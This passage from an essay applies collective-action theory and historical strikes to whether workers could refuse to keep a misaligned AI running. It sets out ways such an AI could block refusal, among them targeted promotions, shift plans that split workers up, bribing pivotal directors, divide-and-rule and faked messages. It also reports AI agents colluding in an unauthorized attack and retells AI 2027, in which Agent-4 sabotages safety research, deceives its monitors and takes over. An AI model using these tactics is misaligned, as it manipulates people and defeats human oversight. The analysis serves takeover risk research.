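The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He concluded that self-interested members of a large group won't act for a shared benefit unless someone compels them or offers a reward that goes only to those who take part. In the example, a strike fund that replaced \$7,700 of the lost wages would be enough, because refusing would then cost \$300. Contempt for strikebreakers has a similar effect, since it makes working less attractive.

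Free riding is a weaker obstacle when the stakes are very high. Someone who thinks the AI threatens their children's lives might value stopping it at \$10 million, so a 0.8% chance of stopping it would be worth \$80,000 to them. But however high the stakes, the same person would still go to work if they were sure nobody else would refuse, because refusing alone would have no chance of success. So among frightened people, expectations about what colleagues will do could matter more than selfishness.

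### Waiting for others to go first

The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied those expectations in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. In his best-known example, a crowd of 100 people is on the edge of a riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will break a window even if no one else has. Another has a threshold of 1, the next has 2, and so on up to 99. The first person's action is enough for the second to join, two rioters are enough for the third, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

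If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would break a window and nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least one more person to join. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference no survey would detect. Yet a newspaper might describe the original crowd as a mob and this one as peaceful citizens with a lone troublemaker.

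The same reasoning applies to a strike. The workers' average anger is a poor guide to whether they will walk out, because a strike can stall at a gap in the sequence of people joining. An AI that knew the crew well might prevent a strike by satisfying only one or two people at the right place in that sequence, perhaps with a promotion that made them slightly more cautious.

Real groups have many people at each threshold. P2P Foundation's *Thresholds and abrupt social change* describes a community in which about 10% will go out on the street whatever anyone else does. Their example is enough for 14% of the community, and the sight of 14% is enough for 19%. In general, if a share $r$ is already acting and $F(r)$ is the share whose thresholds are at or below $r$, participation moves from $r$ to $F(r)$. It stops growing where

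$F(r) = r$

For the data center, the refusal succeeds only if this point lies above half the workforce. The curve may have several such points. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling studied the same kind of process and showed that more than one outcome can be stable. The same 10,000 people could settle with nearly everyone at work or nearly everyone out.

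These models are easy to misuse. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), an essay on the theories that commentators used to explain the Arab Spring, argues that important things were lost as the ideas passed from Granovetter to commentary on the "Twitter Revolution". The essay also describes a natural refinement in which people respond more to those in their own social network than to strangers in a distant city. A technician may care very little that 3,000 people have stopped work at other sites if the three colleagues on the same shift are still working.

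The political scientist Michael Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (1999) shows that even a willing group of friends can fail to act together. For example, four technicians might each be willing to stop work only if sure that at least three of the four will, but each knows only their own friends' attitudes.

Suppose first that the friendships form a square, so that Ana knows Ben and Dan, and Ben knows Ana and Carl. Ana knows that she, Ben and Dan are willing, which makes three, but she doesn't know whether Carl is. If Carl would never stop work, Ben would know of only two willing people, Ana and himself, and would keep working. So Ana can't count on Ben. The others reason the same way, so all four keep working although all are willing.

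Suppose the same number of friendships were arranged so that Ana, Ben and Carl all know one another and Dan knows only Carl. Ana, Ben and Carl would each know that the other two are willing, and that the other two know it too, so the three of them would stop work.

An AI that writes the shift plans largely decides which technicians get to know one another, so it may be able to hinder a joint refusal without forbidding anyone to talk. It therefore matters whether the workers have a way to meet or exchange messages that the AI doesn't run, and whether they use it.

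### Discontent that nobody can see

People who want change may also hide that they do. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to conceal this while the opposition seems weak, which he calls preference falsification. This makes the opposition look smaller and the government look safer than they are. A slight rise in the opposition's apparent size can then make the government's support collapse.

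Suppose a site has 100 technicians. Ten say openly that the AI should be shut down, and forty are content. The other fifty also want it shut down but will say so only if at least twenty people already have. A visitor who hears only the ten critics could conclude that 90% of the staff have no objection. If something then prompts ten of the silent fifty to speak out without waiting, there are twenty open critics, and the forty who were still waiting join them. The number of open critics has gone from 10 to 60 with hardly any change in what people privately think.

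In *Now out of Never*, Kuran applied the idea to the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989, which surprised leaders, participants and observers. East Germans had helped to mislead one another, and in a survey he cites from four months after the Berlin Wall opened, 76% of them said the revolution had totally surprised them.

Kuran's theory explains surprises but can't predict them. A workforce that seems calm may be content or may be hiding its discontent, and the theory fits either case after the event, which makes it hard to test. Silence at the site, which people often rely on when judging leverage, therefore doesn't show that a refusal is unlikely. Open criticism can mislead too, because if criticizing AI is fashionable among the crew, some of the loudest critics may privately be glad of their wages.

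A secret ballot or an anonymous survey could measure what workers privately want if they trust whoever runs it. They would have good reason not to trust survey software that belongs to the AI. An AI that handled everyone's email might also know the workers' private views much better than they knew one another's, so it could tell how close they were to refusing together while each worker was still guessing.

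### Payments to the person who decides

An outsider can also exploit the difference between what a group wants and what each member controls. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) starts with three neighbors who jointly own a piece of green land. A developer wants to buy it at a very low price and cover it with houses. The sale needs at least two of the three votes and would leave all three neighbors worse off.

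Suppose each neighbor would lose 10 from the sale. The developer promises to pay each neighbor who votes for it 11 if that vote is decisive and 0.01 if it isn't. Each neighbor then faces the following choice.

| How many of the other two vote yes | Result of voting yes | Result of voting no |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gains 0.01 | 0 |
| One | Gains 1 (11 minus the loss of 10) | 0 |
| Both | Loses 9.99 | Loses 10 |

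Voting yes is better in every row, so all three do it. The sale passes by three votes to none, so no single vote decided it and nobody earns the 11. The developer pays 0.03 in total, and the three neighbors lose 29.97 between them. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because whatever the three agree, each still does better by voting yes.

Dal Bó gives union members voting on a strike as one example. For the data center, "yes" would mean voting to keep working. But the trick works only if the neighbors believe the developer will pay and the developer can see how each of them voted. It also fails if the sale needs every vote, because each vote is then decisive and each neighbor has to receive the full 11. According to the published version of *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007), the key condition is that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from others. The table shows how the price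 changes with the conditions when each person would lose 10.

| Conditions | What the outsider has to pay in total |
|---|---|
| As above | Almost nothing |
| The votes are secret, so the outsider can pay only for the result | Just over 20 |
| The outsider can offer a simple price for a yes vote, whatever the others do | Just over 20 |
| Voting yes also costs each person 4 in shame or reputation | About 12 |
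| All three must agree to the sale | Just over 30 |

Voters could also protect themselves by signing a contract that fines anyone who votes yes, if they had the money and a court that would enforce it. Another defense is to let the group change its own rules. In Dal Bó's model, if any one member can demand a unanimous decision by secret vote, the outsider again has to compensate everyone in full. But a committee whose members each have a veto may find it hard to decide anything.

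Even the simple offers may cost less than they seem to. In an example from *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, a buyer needs two of three votes, doesn't know how much each member would lose, and assumes that the members will coordinate against it. If the losses are between 0 and 10, the buyer can guarantee success by offering all three members just under 3 for a yes vote, or about 8.9 in total. Guaranteeing success by buying only two votes would cost 20. An offer to the third member makes each of the other two less likely to be decisive, so they will sell for less.

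An AI might be able to make a believable offer of this kind, even though it has no legal personality and a worker could not sue it if the money didn't arrive. Dal Bó assumes the outsider is believable, and suggests that a large company dealing with one legislature after another would want a reputation for keeping its promises. An AI that had paid everyone on time for five years would have such a reputation. The promise would also be unusually safe to make, since the AI would not owe the large payment if everyone voted as expected.

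The trick adds almost nothing against 10,000 technicians, though, because a worker with a 0.8% chance of being pivotal hardly thinks about that case, and ordinary wages already serve the same purpose as the 0.01. It is a bigger threat to small bodies whose members know that their votes count, such as a company's board or a union's executive committee. Suppose a board of seven is to decide by majority whether to keep supplying the AI. If two directors would never take a bribe, Dal Bó's reasoning suggests that the board can defend itself by requiring five votes to continue. The AI then needs all five of the other directors, so each of them is decisive and will want full compensation.

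The model also leaves out law enforcement. A director who received such an offer could take it to a prosecutor, who would then have a witness and a written record of what the AI wanted. One honest director out of seven might therefore hinder the AI more by reporting the offer than by voting.

### One group against another

A ruler can use a similar trick on groups that are already organized. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, ask how rulers who plunder their countries stay in power when nearly everyone would gain by removing them. In their model, two groups of producers must cooperate to depose the ruler. If one group proposes it, the ruler taxes that group very heavily and gives the proceeds to the other, whose agreement is still needed. Each group can foresee this, so neither proposes it, and the ruler never has to make the payment.

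Some invented numbers show when this works. Two groups each produce 10 a year, and the ruler takes 6 from each, leaving them 4. Without the ruler they would keep all 10. If the first group rebels, the ruler takes everything it has produced this year, gives it to the second group and lets the second group off its own tax. By staying loyal, the second group has 20 this year and goes back to 4 a year afterwards. By joining the rebellion, it has 10 every year. Loyalty brings 10 more now and 6 less in every later year. With $\delta$ measuring patience as in Thompson's model, the group stays loyal if

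$10 > \dfrac{6\delta}{1-\delta}$

This holds when $\delta$ is below 0.625. A group with a higher $\delta$ would care enough about the future to join the rebellion, and the threat would fail. If the ruler can add 20 of oil income to the bribe, the loyal group gets 30 more this year, and the limit rises to about 0.83. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise conclude that such rulers do better when they have income from natural resources or foreign aid and when their opponents are shortsighted.

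The ruler needs less trust than the developer does, because the second group only has to believe that it will get this year's money, not a promise about later years. But the ruler has to find out which group moved first and respond before the second group decides. The ruler also needs the power to tax. An AI that steered a government could have that power, but one that only ran companies would have to close one site and give its contracts to another, a familiar response to a workforce that causes trouble.

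Suppose the staff of a power company and the staff of a chip plant both want to stop the same AI. If the power company's staff announce first that they will stop work, the AI can punish the power company and offer the chip plant a large contract. If both announce on the same morning, the AI has no second group left to buy off. But they would have to plan this together in private, and the AI may be reading their mail.

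### When a few people are enough

All of these obstacles shrink when the AI depends on only a few people. Suppose the site also needs 12 control-room operators who could not be replaced within months, and that seven of them have to refuse. With the same \$8,000 cost, \$50,000 gain and even odds for each colleague, the chance that exactly six of the other 11 refuse is about 23%. That is above the 16% needed to make refusing worthwhile, while the technicians' 0.8% was far below it. Twelve people can also meet in one of their homes, and they would notice if someone was hiding an opinion.

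The operators' small number also makes them cheaper to bribe. Paying each one the full \$50,000 would cost the AI \$600,000, compared with \$500 million for all 10,000 workers. Since small groups coordinate well, the most important question is whether the operators would take the money. Operators who think the AI might kill their families won't take \$50,000, and an AI couldn't easily make them an offer without revealing what it is trying to prevent.

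A refusal also doesn't have to include everyone or come from one particular trade. At the data center, it could succeed with 4,999 people still at work. If the technicians can't reach 5,000, the operators might still reach seven, and a delivery company that stopped bringing fuel could shut the data center down without either group. The AI has to prevent all of these refusals, since any one of them could stop it. Its opponents have this advantage only where it has no replacements ready. The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981 failed because the government could replace the strikers.

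A shared signal can change expectations very quickly. In Granovetter's crowd with the gap, one person acts and 99 wait. If everyone comes to believe that two people have acted, the two people with thresholds of 2 join in, which makes three, and the rest follow one by one until all 100 have acted. The belief that starts this doesn't have to be true. Bank runs work in much the same way, since customers who trust their bank will still withdraw their money if they expect others to.

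The best signals are public, because people need to know that their colleagues have seen them too. In Chwe's square, a notice on the wall that named all four technicians as willing would be enough to get them all to refuse. A court ruling, a televised warning from the system's developers or a strike date set by a union could be the public signal for a larger group. People can also pledge to stop work only if 5,000 others sign the same pledge. Nobody who signs has to fear stopping alone, although some people will still hope that enough others sign without them.

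An AI that ran the site's messaging system could also use signals, by delaying the news that people at another site had stopped or by falsely reporting that they had gone back to work. In Granovetter's crowd, that would be enough to restore the gap. But a worker who found out would have a strong new reason to refuse and would probably tell everyone, so the AI would have to weigh that risk against the gain from a few days' confusion.

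### Whether AI systems would coordinate better

Workers could coordinate a refusal more easily if AI systems also had trouble coordinating with each other. If many AIs served different owners, those loyal to people could warn the workers, count the pledges and check the messages. If the AIs all acted together against people, the workers would lose that help, and no rival system would be available to replace the misaligned AI when they shut it down.

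In an online exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, the economist Robin Hanson said he could believe that AI systems would become powerful, but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against people. Kokotajlo had compared people to horses, which lost their place in the economy to machines. Hanson answered that horses are terrible at coordinating, and that they didn't build humans and bring them into horse society, each to serve a particular horse.

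Kokotajlo agreed that horses are bad at coordinating and thought this supported his own side. He wrote that horses could have joined together and crushed the humans at some point in prehistory, and that even in the twentieth century they could have gone on strike and bargained for better working conditions. They weren't smart enough, and he thinks people will be in the same position with AIs. He gave several reasons to expect AIs to coordinate better than people. People are far from the best possible coordinators, so something should eventually surpass them. AIs may have methods that people lack, such as reading each other's code to check a promise. Human groups have also become better at coordinating over the centuries. And people have managed coups and uprisings, so slightly more capable conspirators should manage them too.

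Kokotajlo answered Hanson's point about service with a story about an island, Atlantis, whose law forbids its people to understand foreign ideas but lets them use foreign tools. Europeans come as traders, servants and craftsmen, on terms the islanders choose. Three centuries later they outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run the whole economy. He thinks it very implausible that the islanders would still be in charge, even though each European started out in somebody's service.

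The story gives a good reason to doubt that those who start as servants will stay subordinate. It is less convincing about coalitions, because the Europeans all come from one continent and differ obviously from the islanders. AIs from rival companies might have no more in common with one another than with the people they work for. Kokotajlo replied that rivals can fight each other and still gang up on a third party, as the European powers did while dividing up other continents. He accepted that developers might be able to train AIs to be bad at coordinating, for example by rewarding them for betraying one another, but he didn't expect this to happen by default.

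Other skeptics think AIs' ability to coordinate will grow gradually, so people would see the early, clumsy attempts and have time to respond. They add that copies of one system needn't share a goal, since each could seek resources for itself. Others reply that people have noticed some dangers, such as climate change, for years and done little about them.

The horse comparison also leaves out how much better people are than horses at refusing together. People have unions, laws, newspapers and long practice in organizing against employers. The technicians don't need to coordinate as well as AIs, because they only need to get 5,001 people to stay home for longer than the supplies last.

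AIs with bad intentions would face some of the same difficulties as the workers. A misaligned system that wanted allies would have to reveal itself without being sure how many others would join, and a loyal system could report it. Copies of the same model have an advantage because each can guess what the others would do by considering what it would do itself, even if they have never been in contact. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that hundreds of the agents had cooperated without authorization. Cooperation is easiest among agents from a single company, so for workers who hope to rely on a rival company's system, it is more important to find out whether that system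 would join such agents or report them.

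## Checking that judgement against past refusals to work

Each person in a large refusal faces the same bad bargain as the technicians, yet whole populations have sometimes refused to cooperate with a ruler and won. The American political scientist Gene Sharp spent his career cataloguing such refusals and drew a theory of power from them. Martin (1989) explains and criticizes the theory in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*. Sharp divides society into rulers and subjects, and he lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, people to do the work, skills and knowledge, material resources, the means to punish, and intangible factors. In his theory, all six depend on subjects' obedience, so a ruler loses power when enough subjects actively stop obeying, while grumbling alone has no effect.

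Sharp lists seven reasons people obey: habit, fear of punishment, a sense of duty, self-interest, identification with the ruler, indifference, and lack of self-confidence. Habit, self-interest and indifference would probably be enough to keep a well-paid data center crew working, so an AI could keep them working without threatening them.

Martin's main complaint is that the theory treats obedience as a choice that each person makes separately. A factory's employees could in principle all leave and make the same goods somewhere else, but the police would evict them from anyone else's property and the company would hire new workers. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates, so it is hard to say who the ruler is. *A feminist critique of Gene Sharp's approach* similarly objects that consent can't explain men's power over women. Martin thinks the theory works best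 when there is an obvious oppressor, and notes that Sharp kept returning to Stalin and Hitler. An AI that acts through companies and ministries would look much more like Martin's bureaucracy than like a dictator.

Another critic, Koen Koch, argued that a modern state has gathered so many sources of power that losing public support would hardly affect it. Martin answers that Sharp counts police, soldiers and officials among the subjects, so their refusal matters too. That answer holds as long as people do those jobs, but Koch would be right if machines took them over.

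As Martin admits, Sharp has a practical advantage over his critics because activists can use his theory. The theory also makes a claim that can be tested against history.

### Berlin, the Ruhr and Myanmar

| | Kapp Putsch, Germany, March 1920 | Occupied Ruhr, Germany, 1923 | Myanmar, from February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who refused | Workers across the country and civil servants in Berlin | Miners, railway workers and officials | Doctors, teachers, bank staff, railway workers and civil servants |
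| How many | Up to 12 million | Hundreds of thousands | Several hundred thousand of about a million state employees, by opposition estimates |
| Who paid them | Few needed support for so short a time | The German government | Donors, and later a rival government |
| How long it lasted | The coup collapsed in five days | More than eight months | Most intense in the first months, and unresolved after more than five years |
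| What followed | The government returned, and an armed rising broke out in the Ruhr | Germany gave up, and the occupiers stayed until 1925 | Civil war, with the army still in power in late 2026 |

On Saturday, March 13, 1920, a brigade of right-wing troops marched into Berlin to install Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. The army's leaders in the capital declined to fire on fellow soldiers, so the elected government fled the city. Before it left, an appeal for a general strike went out in the names of its Social Democratic members, and the unions joined. By Monday Berlin had no trams or newspapers and very little electricity. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money without the signature of an authorized official, and on Wednesday he gave up.

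Historians disagree about whether the strikers or the officials did more to stop Kapp. The officials had the easier decision, because a clerk who refused him was obeying the lawful government in Stuttgart, and under the usual rules Kapp's signature was worthless. The strike was harder to end than to start. In the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, left-wing workers turned it into an armed rising of at least 50,000 people, and the restored government sent troops who killed more than 1,000 of them. Some of those troops came from units that had sympathized with the coup.

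Three years later, workers in the Ruhr refused again. French and Belgian troops had occupied the region in January 1923 because Germany had fallen behind on its reparations for the First World War. The German government told officials and railway workers to ignore the occupiers' orders, and paid companies to keep idle workers on their books. It also had to import coal to replace the Ruhr's. Printing money to cover these costs made an existing inflation catastrophic. A dollar cost about 18,000 marks in January and nearly 100 million in September.

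The occupiers expelled some 140,000 people, including officials and their families, and ran the trains with their own railwaymen. In August about 3.5 million workers across Germany struck against the government that had been funding the refusal, and the chancellor, Wilhelm Cuno, resigned. His successor ended the resistance on September 26. The refusal may still have achieved something, since France had found the occupation expensive and in 1924 accepted a plan that eased Germany's payments.

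A state could support strikers at a data center without being ruined by the wages alone. At \$1,000 a week each, paying all 10,000 technicians in the earlier example for 30 weeks would cost \$300 million. Germany's deeper problem was that its main source of coal was the mines it was paying people to leave idle. A government that depended on the data center to run its tax office and hospitals would be in the same position, because it could easily pay the strikers but might not be able to do without the work they had stopped.

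Myanmar's army seized power on February 1, 2021, and detained Aung San Suu Kyi, who led the elected government. Medical workers walked out within days and others followed. Bank employees shut down the central bank and most private banks from February 8 to cut off the army's cash. Soldiers shot demonstrators, and the army evicted striking railway workers from state housing. By May the army had suspended about 125,000 of the country's roughly 430,000 schoolteachers. Elected politicians in hiding and exile formed a rival government in April and raised money for the strikers, partly through an online lottery, but could not replace most strikers' salaries.

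Myanmar's generals had income that a strike by teachers couldn't cut off. The army owned conglomerates, and foreign buyers paid for the country's natural gas in dollars. Most soldiers also stayed loyal. They lived on bases with their families, where they heard little from the people they were shooting at. Many of the army's opponents took up arms, and the protests gave way to a civil war. The army ended its state of emergency in July 2025 and began holding elections that December. It had already dissolved Aung San Suu Kyi's party, and the party the army backed won. Almost six years after the coup, the resistance and the war continue.

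In all three cases, large numbers of people refused. Kapp failed quickly because he had neither money nor staff of his own and needed Berlin's officials from the first day. The French had an army and a treasury at home, and the generals in Myanmar had income from gas. Those rulers also depended on somebody's obedience, as Sharp would say, but the people they depended on most were French taxpayers, gas workers and soldiers, most of whom weren't refusing.

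### How often such campaigns win

Three cases are too few to give a success rate. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan looked for one in 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. They counted a campaign as a success only if it reached its goal within about a year of its peak and its own efforts had brought this about, so a government's fall to a foreign invasion didn't count. Even India's independence movement didn't count as a success for nonviolence, because Britain's weakness had also been decisive.

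*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the list to 628 campaigns up to 2019. Of these, 325 relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods and 303 involved organized armed resistance. The table shows the outcomes of the 565 campaigns that had ended.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

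Chenoweth attributes the gap to nonviolent campaigns attracting more people from more parts of society, some of whom have friends and relatives among those who keep the ruler in power. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, white business owners began to support the movement against apartheid after waves of strikes and boycotts. Chenoweth found that the gap remained after accounting for the type of government, its military strength and how harshly it responded.

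Campaigns have succeeded less often since 2010. Fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and 8% of violent ones have succeeded, although more nonviolent campaigns began in the 2010s than in any other decade since 1900. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, where Chenoweth works, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. This doesn't conflict with the 34% figure, which covers a wider range of campaigns.

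Governments may have learned how to respond. Waging Nonviolence (2017) describes three methods Chenoweth identified: rewarding the loyalty of elites, infiltrating and dividing the opposition, and strengthening the government's claim to be legitimate. By 2020 Chenoweth thought that changes in the campaigns themselves explained more. Average participation at the peak fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organizers relied on social media, which brings out crowds quickly but also helps the authorities watch them. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns also had a violent fringe, up from about a third. The campaigns also held marches where earlier ones might have called general strikes.

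That last change matters most for judging whether workers could stop AI. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that Chenoweth found strikes and boycotts often weaken a government more than huge demonstrations do. Chenoweth gives the example of hospital workers in Hong Kong, who struck in February 2020 because the government wouldn't close the border with mainland China to keep the coronavirus out. The government then closed all but three of its border checkpoints. The strikers did essential work and demanded a specific policy change, not the fall of the government, which stayed in power.

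Three Acres and Cow's *Who benefits from strong but false claims about the empirical success* (2025), a blog post, quotes one objection to how the researchers coded the data. To count as violent, a campaign typically had to cause at least 1,000 battle deaths, a threshold the researchers later lowered to 25, and the data have no measure of riots or unarmed violence. So a movement that broke windows and fought the police could still count as nonviolent. Chenoweth's own figures partly support this, since about 40% of the nonviolent campaigns had a violent fringe. The 51% therefore measures campaigns that fell short of war, and doesn't show whether strict nonviolence works.

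More importantly here, the list contains only campaigns that grew large enough for researchers to notice. It leaves out cases where workers wanted to refuse but each waited for someone else to begin, and cases where nobody knew there was anything to resist. The 51% is the chance of success once a mass campaign exists. The chance that people under a bad ruler will free themselves is lower, and nobody knows by how much.

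### The week OpenAI's staff threatened to leave

Workers at an AI company have used their full leverage at least once. On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to put OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors. By Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Soon more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees had signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the board left.

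Events followed Sharp's theory closely. The board had every legal right to dismiss Altman, but a company without staff would have been worth nothing to it. The employees also escaped the free-rider problem, because Microsoft's offer meant anyone who left would lose little, even if few others left.

OpenAI's employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. The company was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued it at around \$86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Money was probably not their only motive, because the board had explained its decision very poorly and many employees trusted Altman. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, but that his conduct hadn't required his removal.

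Whoever was right, OpenAI's employees used their power to overrule the board that oversaw the company. People who put their hopes in refusal usually imagine the opposite, with workers trying to stop a dangerous system while their bosses keep it running. If a board decided to switch off a profitable AI that it suspected of being misaligned, the staff might well threaten to leave again, even if the AI didn't ask them to.

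### A petition with its employers' blessing

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies acted together for the opposite purpose. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work. The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and its website later listed 1,171. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

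Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement didn't yet ask any company to slow down. It didn't threaten a strike either, so the employers had nothing to resist. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The signatories were like the managers who would accept an order to close as long as their rivals had to close too.

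Only a small share of employees signed the open letter. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn, and the blogger thezvi reproduces his count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and its DeepMind lab | 199 | 1.9% |

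In 2023 more than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter that could have destroyed the company. In 2026 about 3% of a much larger staff signed a mild request that the company supported. The comparison shows how far the 2026 signatories were from being able to stop anything by leaving, although they were more senior than average, and a few dozen irreplaceable researchers might matter more than thousands of other employees. It doesn't show that employees care more about a chief executive than about safety, because the two letters asked for different things.

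Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, thought the statement played down the danger. He wrote that a bridge would "be closed immediately" if experts disagreed this much about its safety. thezvi agreed with much of this but defended the vagueness because it let so many people sign without agreeing on how bad the risk was or when to act. Another defense is that the statement let signatories see one another. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Similarly, the notice on the wall would have given Chwe's four technicians the common knowledge they needed to act.

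Within months there were many proposals for slowing AI. A week after the statement, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tentatively argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that the United States could start with rules for its own companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argued that slowing down would reduce the United States' lead by less than people assume, partly because Chinese companies learn so much from American models, but added that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so governments and rivals could track progress by watching the score fall. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI also agreed to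 let some outside evaluators work inside the company.

The US government had agreed to much less. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord that AI companies signed at the White House on September 29. They promised internal controls, teams to check those controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee at each company to make sure problems get fixed. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies, has warned against letting them use safety fears to win rules that shut out competitors. None of these measures could make a company slow down. The accord's last safeguard is a board committee, and OpenAI's staff defeated their company's board in five days.

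### What the successes had in common

The refusals during the Kapp Putsch and in the OpenAI letter had little in common politically, but both succeeded within a week and had the same four advantages: everyone could see that something had happened, people had another authority to turn to, people inside the institution joined in, and the fight was short.

| | Rival authority | Unmistakable event | Insiders who joined | Short fight |
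|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapp Putsch | Elected government in Stuttgart | Troops in the capital | Civil servants and the central bank | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Altman, with Microsoft behind him | The dismissal | The interim chief executive and a board member | Yes |
| Ruhr | German government | The invasion | Officials and railway managers | No |
| Myanmar | Politicians in hiding and exile | The coup | Many civil servants, few soldiers | No |

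The failed refusals had most of these advantages too, so the advantages are far from a guarantee. A short fight may also be a result of success, since any refusal that works quickly will be short. The successful fights were short because Kapp and OpenAI's board immediately needed the people who refused and had no substitute for them, whereas France and the generals in Myanmar could wait.

An AI that never announced itself would give workers no unmistakable event to react to. Nobody would see troops in the streets, and the crew would keep the pumps running as usual. Someone else would have to provide such an event, for instance by publishing proof that the system was misaligned. The attack on Hugging Face partly served as one for the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan reports that the breach seems to have spread alarm inside the AI companies just before the statement came out. But a more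 patient system would try to avoid causing such a breach.

Whether people could turn to a rival authority would depend on what the AI controlled. If a misaligned AI ran one company, the crew could obey a regulator or a court instead, and a technician who closed the valve on a judge's order would be acting like the clerks who ignored Kapp. But if the AI steered the government through its advisers, the lawful orders would be to keep the site open. The habit of following lawful orders, which led Berlin's officials to reject Kapp, would then lead officials to side with the AI, and the technicians who refused would look like the ones attempting a coup. Insiders might still join the technicians, but they would have to break the rules.

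A dispute over a data center's cooling could be short, but it would stop the AI at only one site. If the AI also ran in fifty other data centers, it would lose about a fiftieth of its computing power when one crew refused to work, and it would learn which crew to replace. To win as quickly as the Berlin strikers did in 1920, crews at most of those sites would have to stop work within a few days of one another, and they would need to hear the call to strike through a channel the AI didn't run.

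## Working through published takeover scenarios

Kapp gave up after five days because the officials he needed wouldn't work for him. The AIs in published takeover scenarios also need people, usually for a year or more, yet nobody refuses them in time. Four of these scenarios are useful test cases for the five questions, because each must specify who keeps working and why.

### AI 2027

AI 2027 is a forecast in story form that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain relies on an AI, Agent-4, for most of its research. In autumn 2027, a weaker AI that monitors Agent-4 notices that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise is added to its processing, as if it had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover more than its tasks require. The safety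 team writes a memo, somebody leaks it to the New York Times, and the public is furious. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

People therefore know that something may be wrong, and so few of them make the decision that one changed vote would have tied the committee. The warning signs then stop, because Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. By December 2027 Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, who talk to it for hours a day and would hate to lose it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that people could still probably "pull the plug" then, and that this was probably the last month in which they had any plausible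 chance of controlling their future.

But Agent-5 needs human labor most after that date. In 2028 the American and Chinese governments, each afraid of the other, create special economic zones for new factories. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay and company shares, and Agent-5 directs them through their phones and through glasses that display instructions. Discussing this stage in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said he expected an AI to pay millions of people at first, including unskilled workers whom it would coach through every step, like a "moist robot". By the end of 2028 the zones in the story are producing a million robots a month. Denain and Rivière thought 5 to 10 million humanoids a year was plausible by the end of 2030, so the story is much faster, though it counts robots of many kinds, designed by a superintelligence.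 In 2029 people realize that they are obsolete, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

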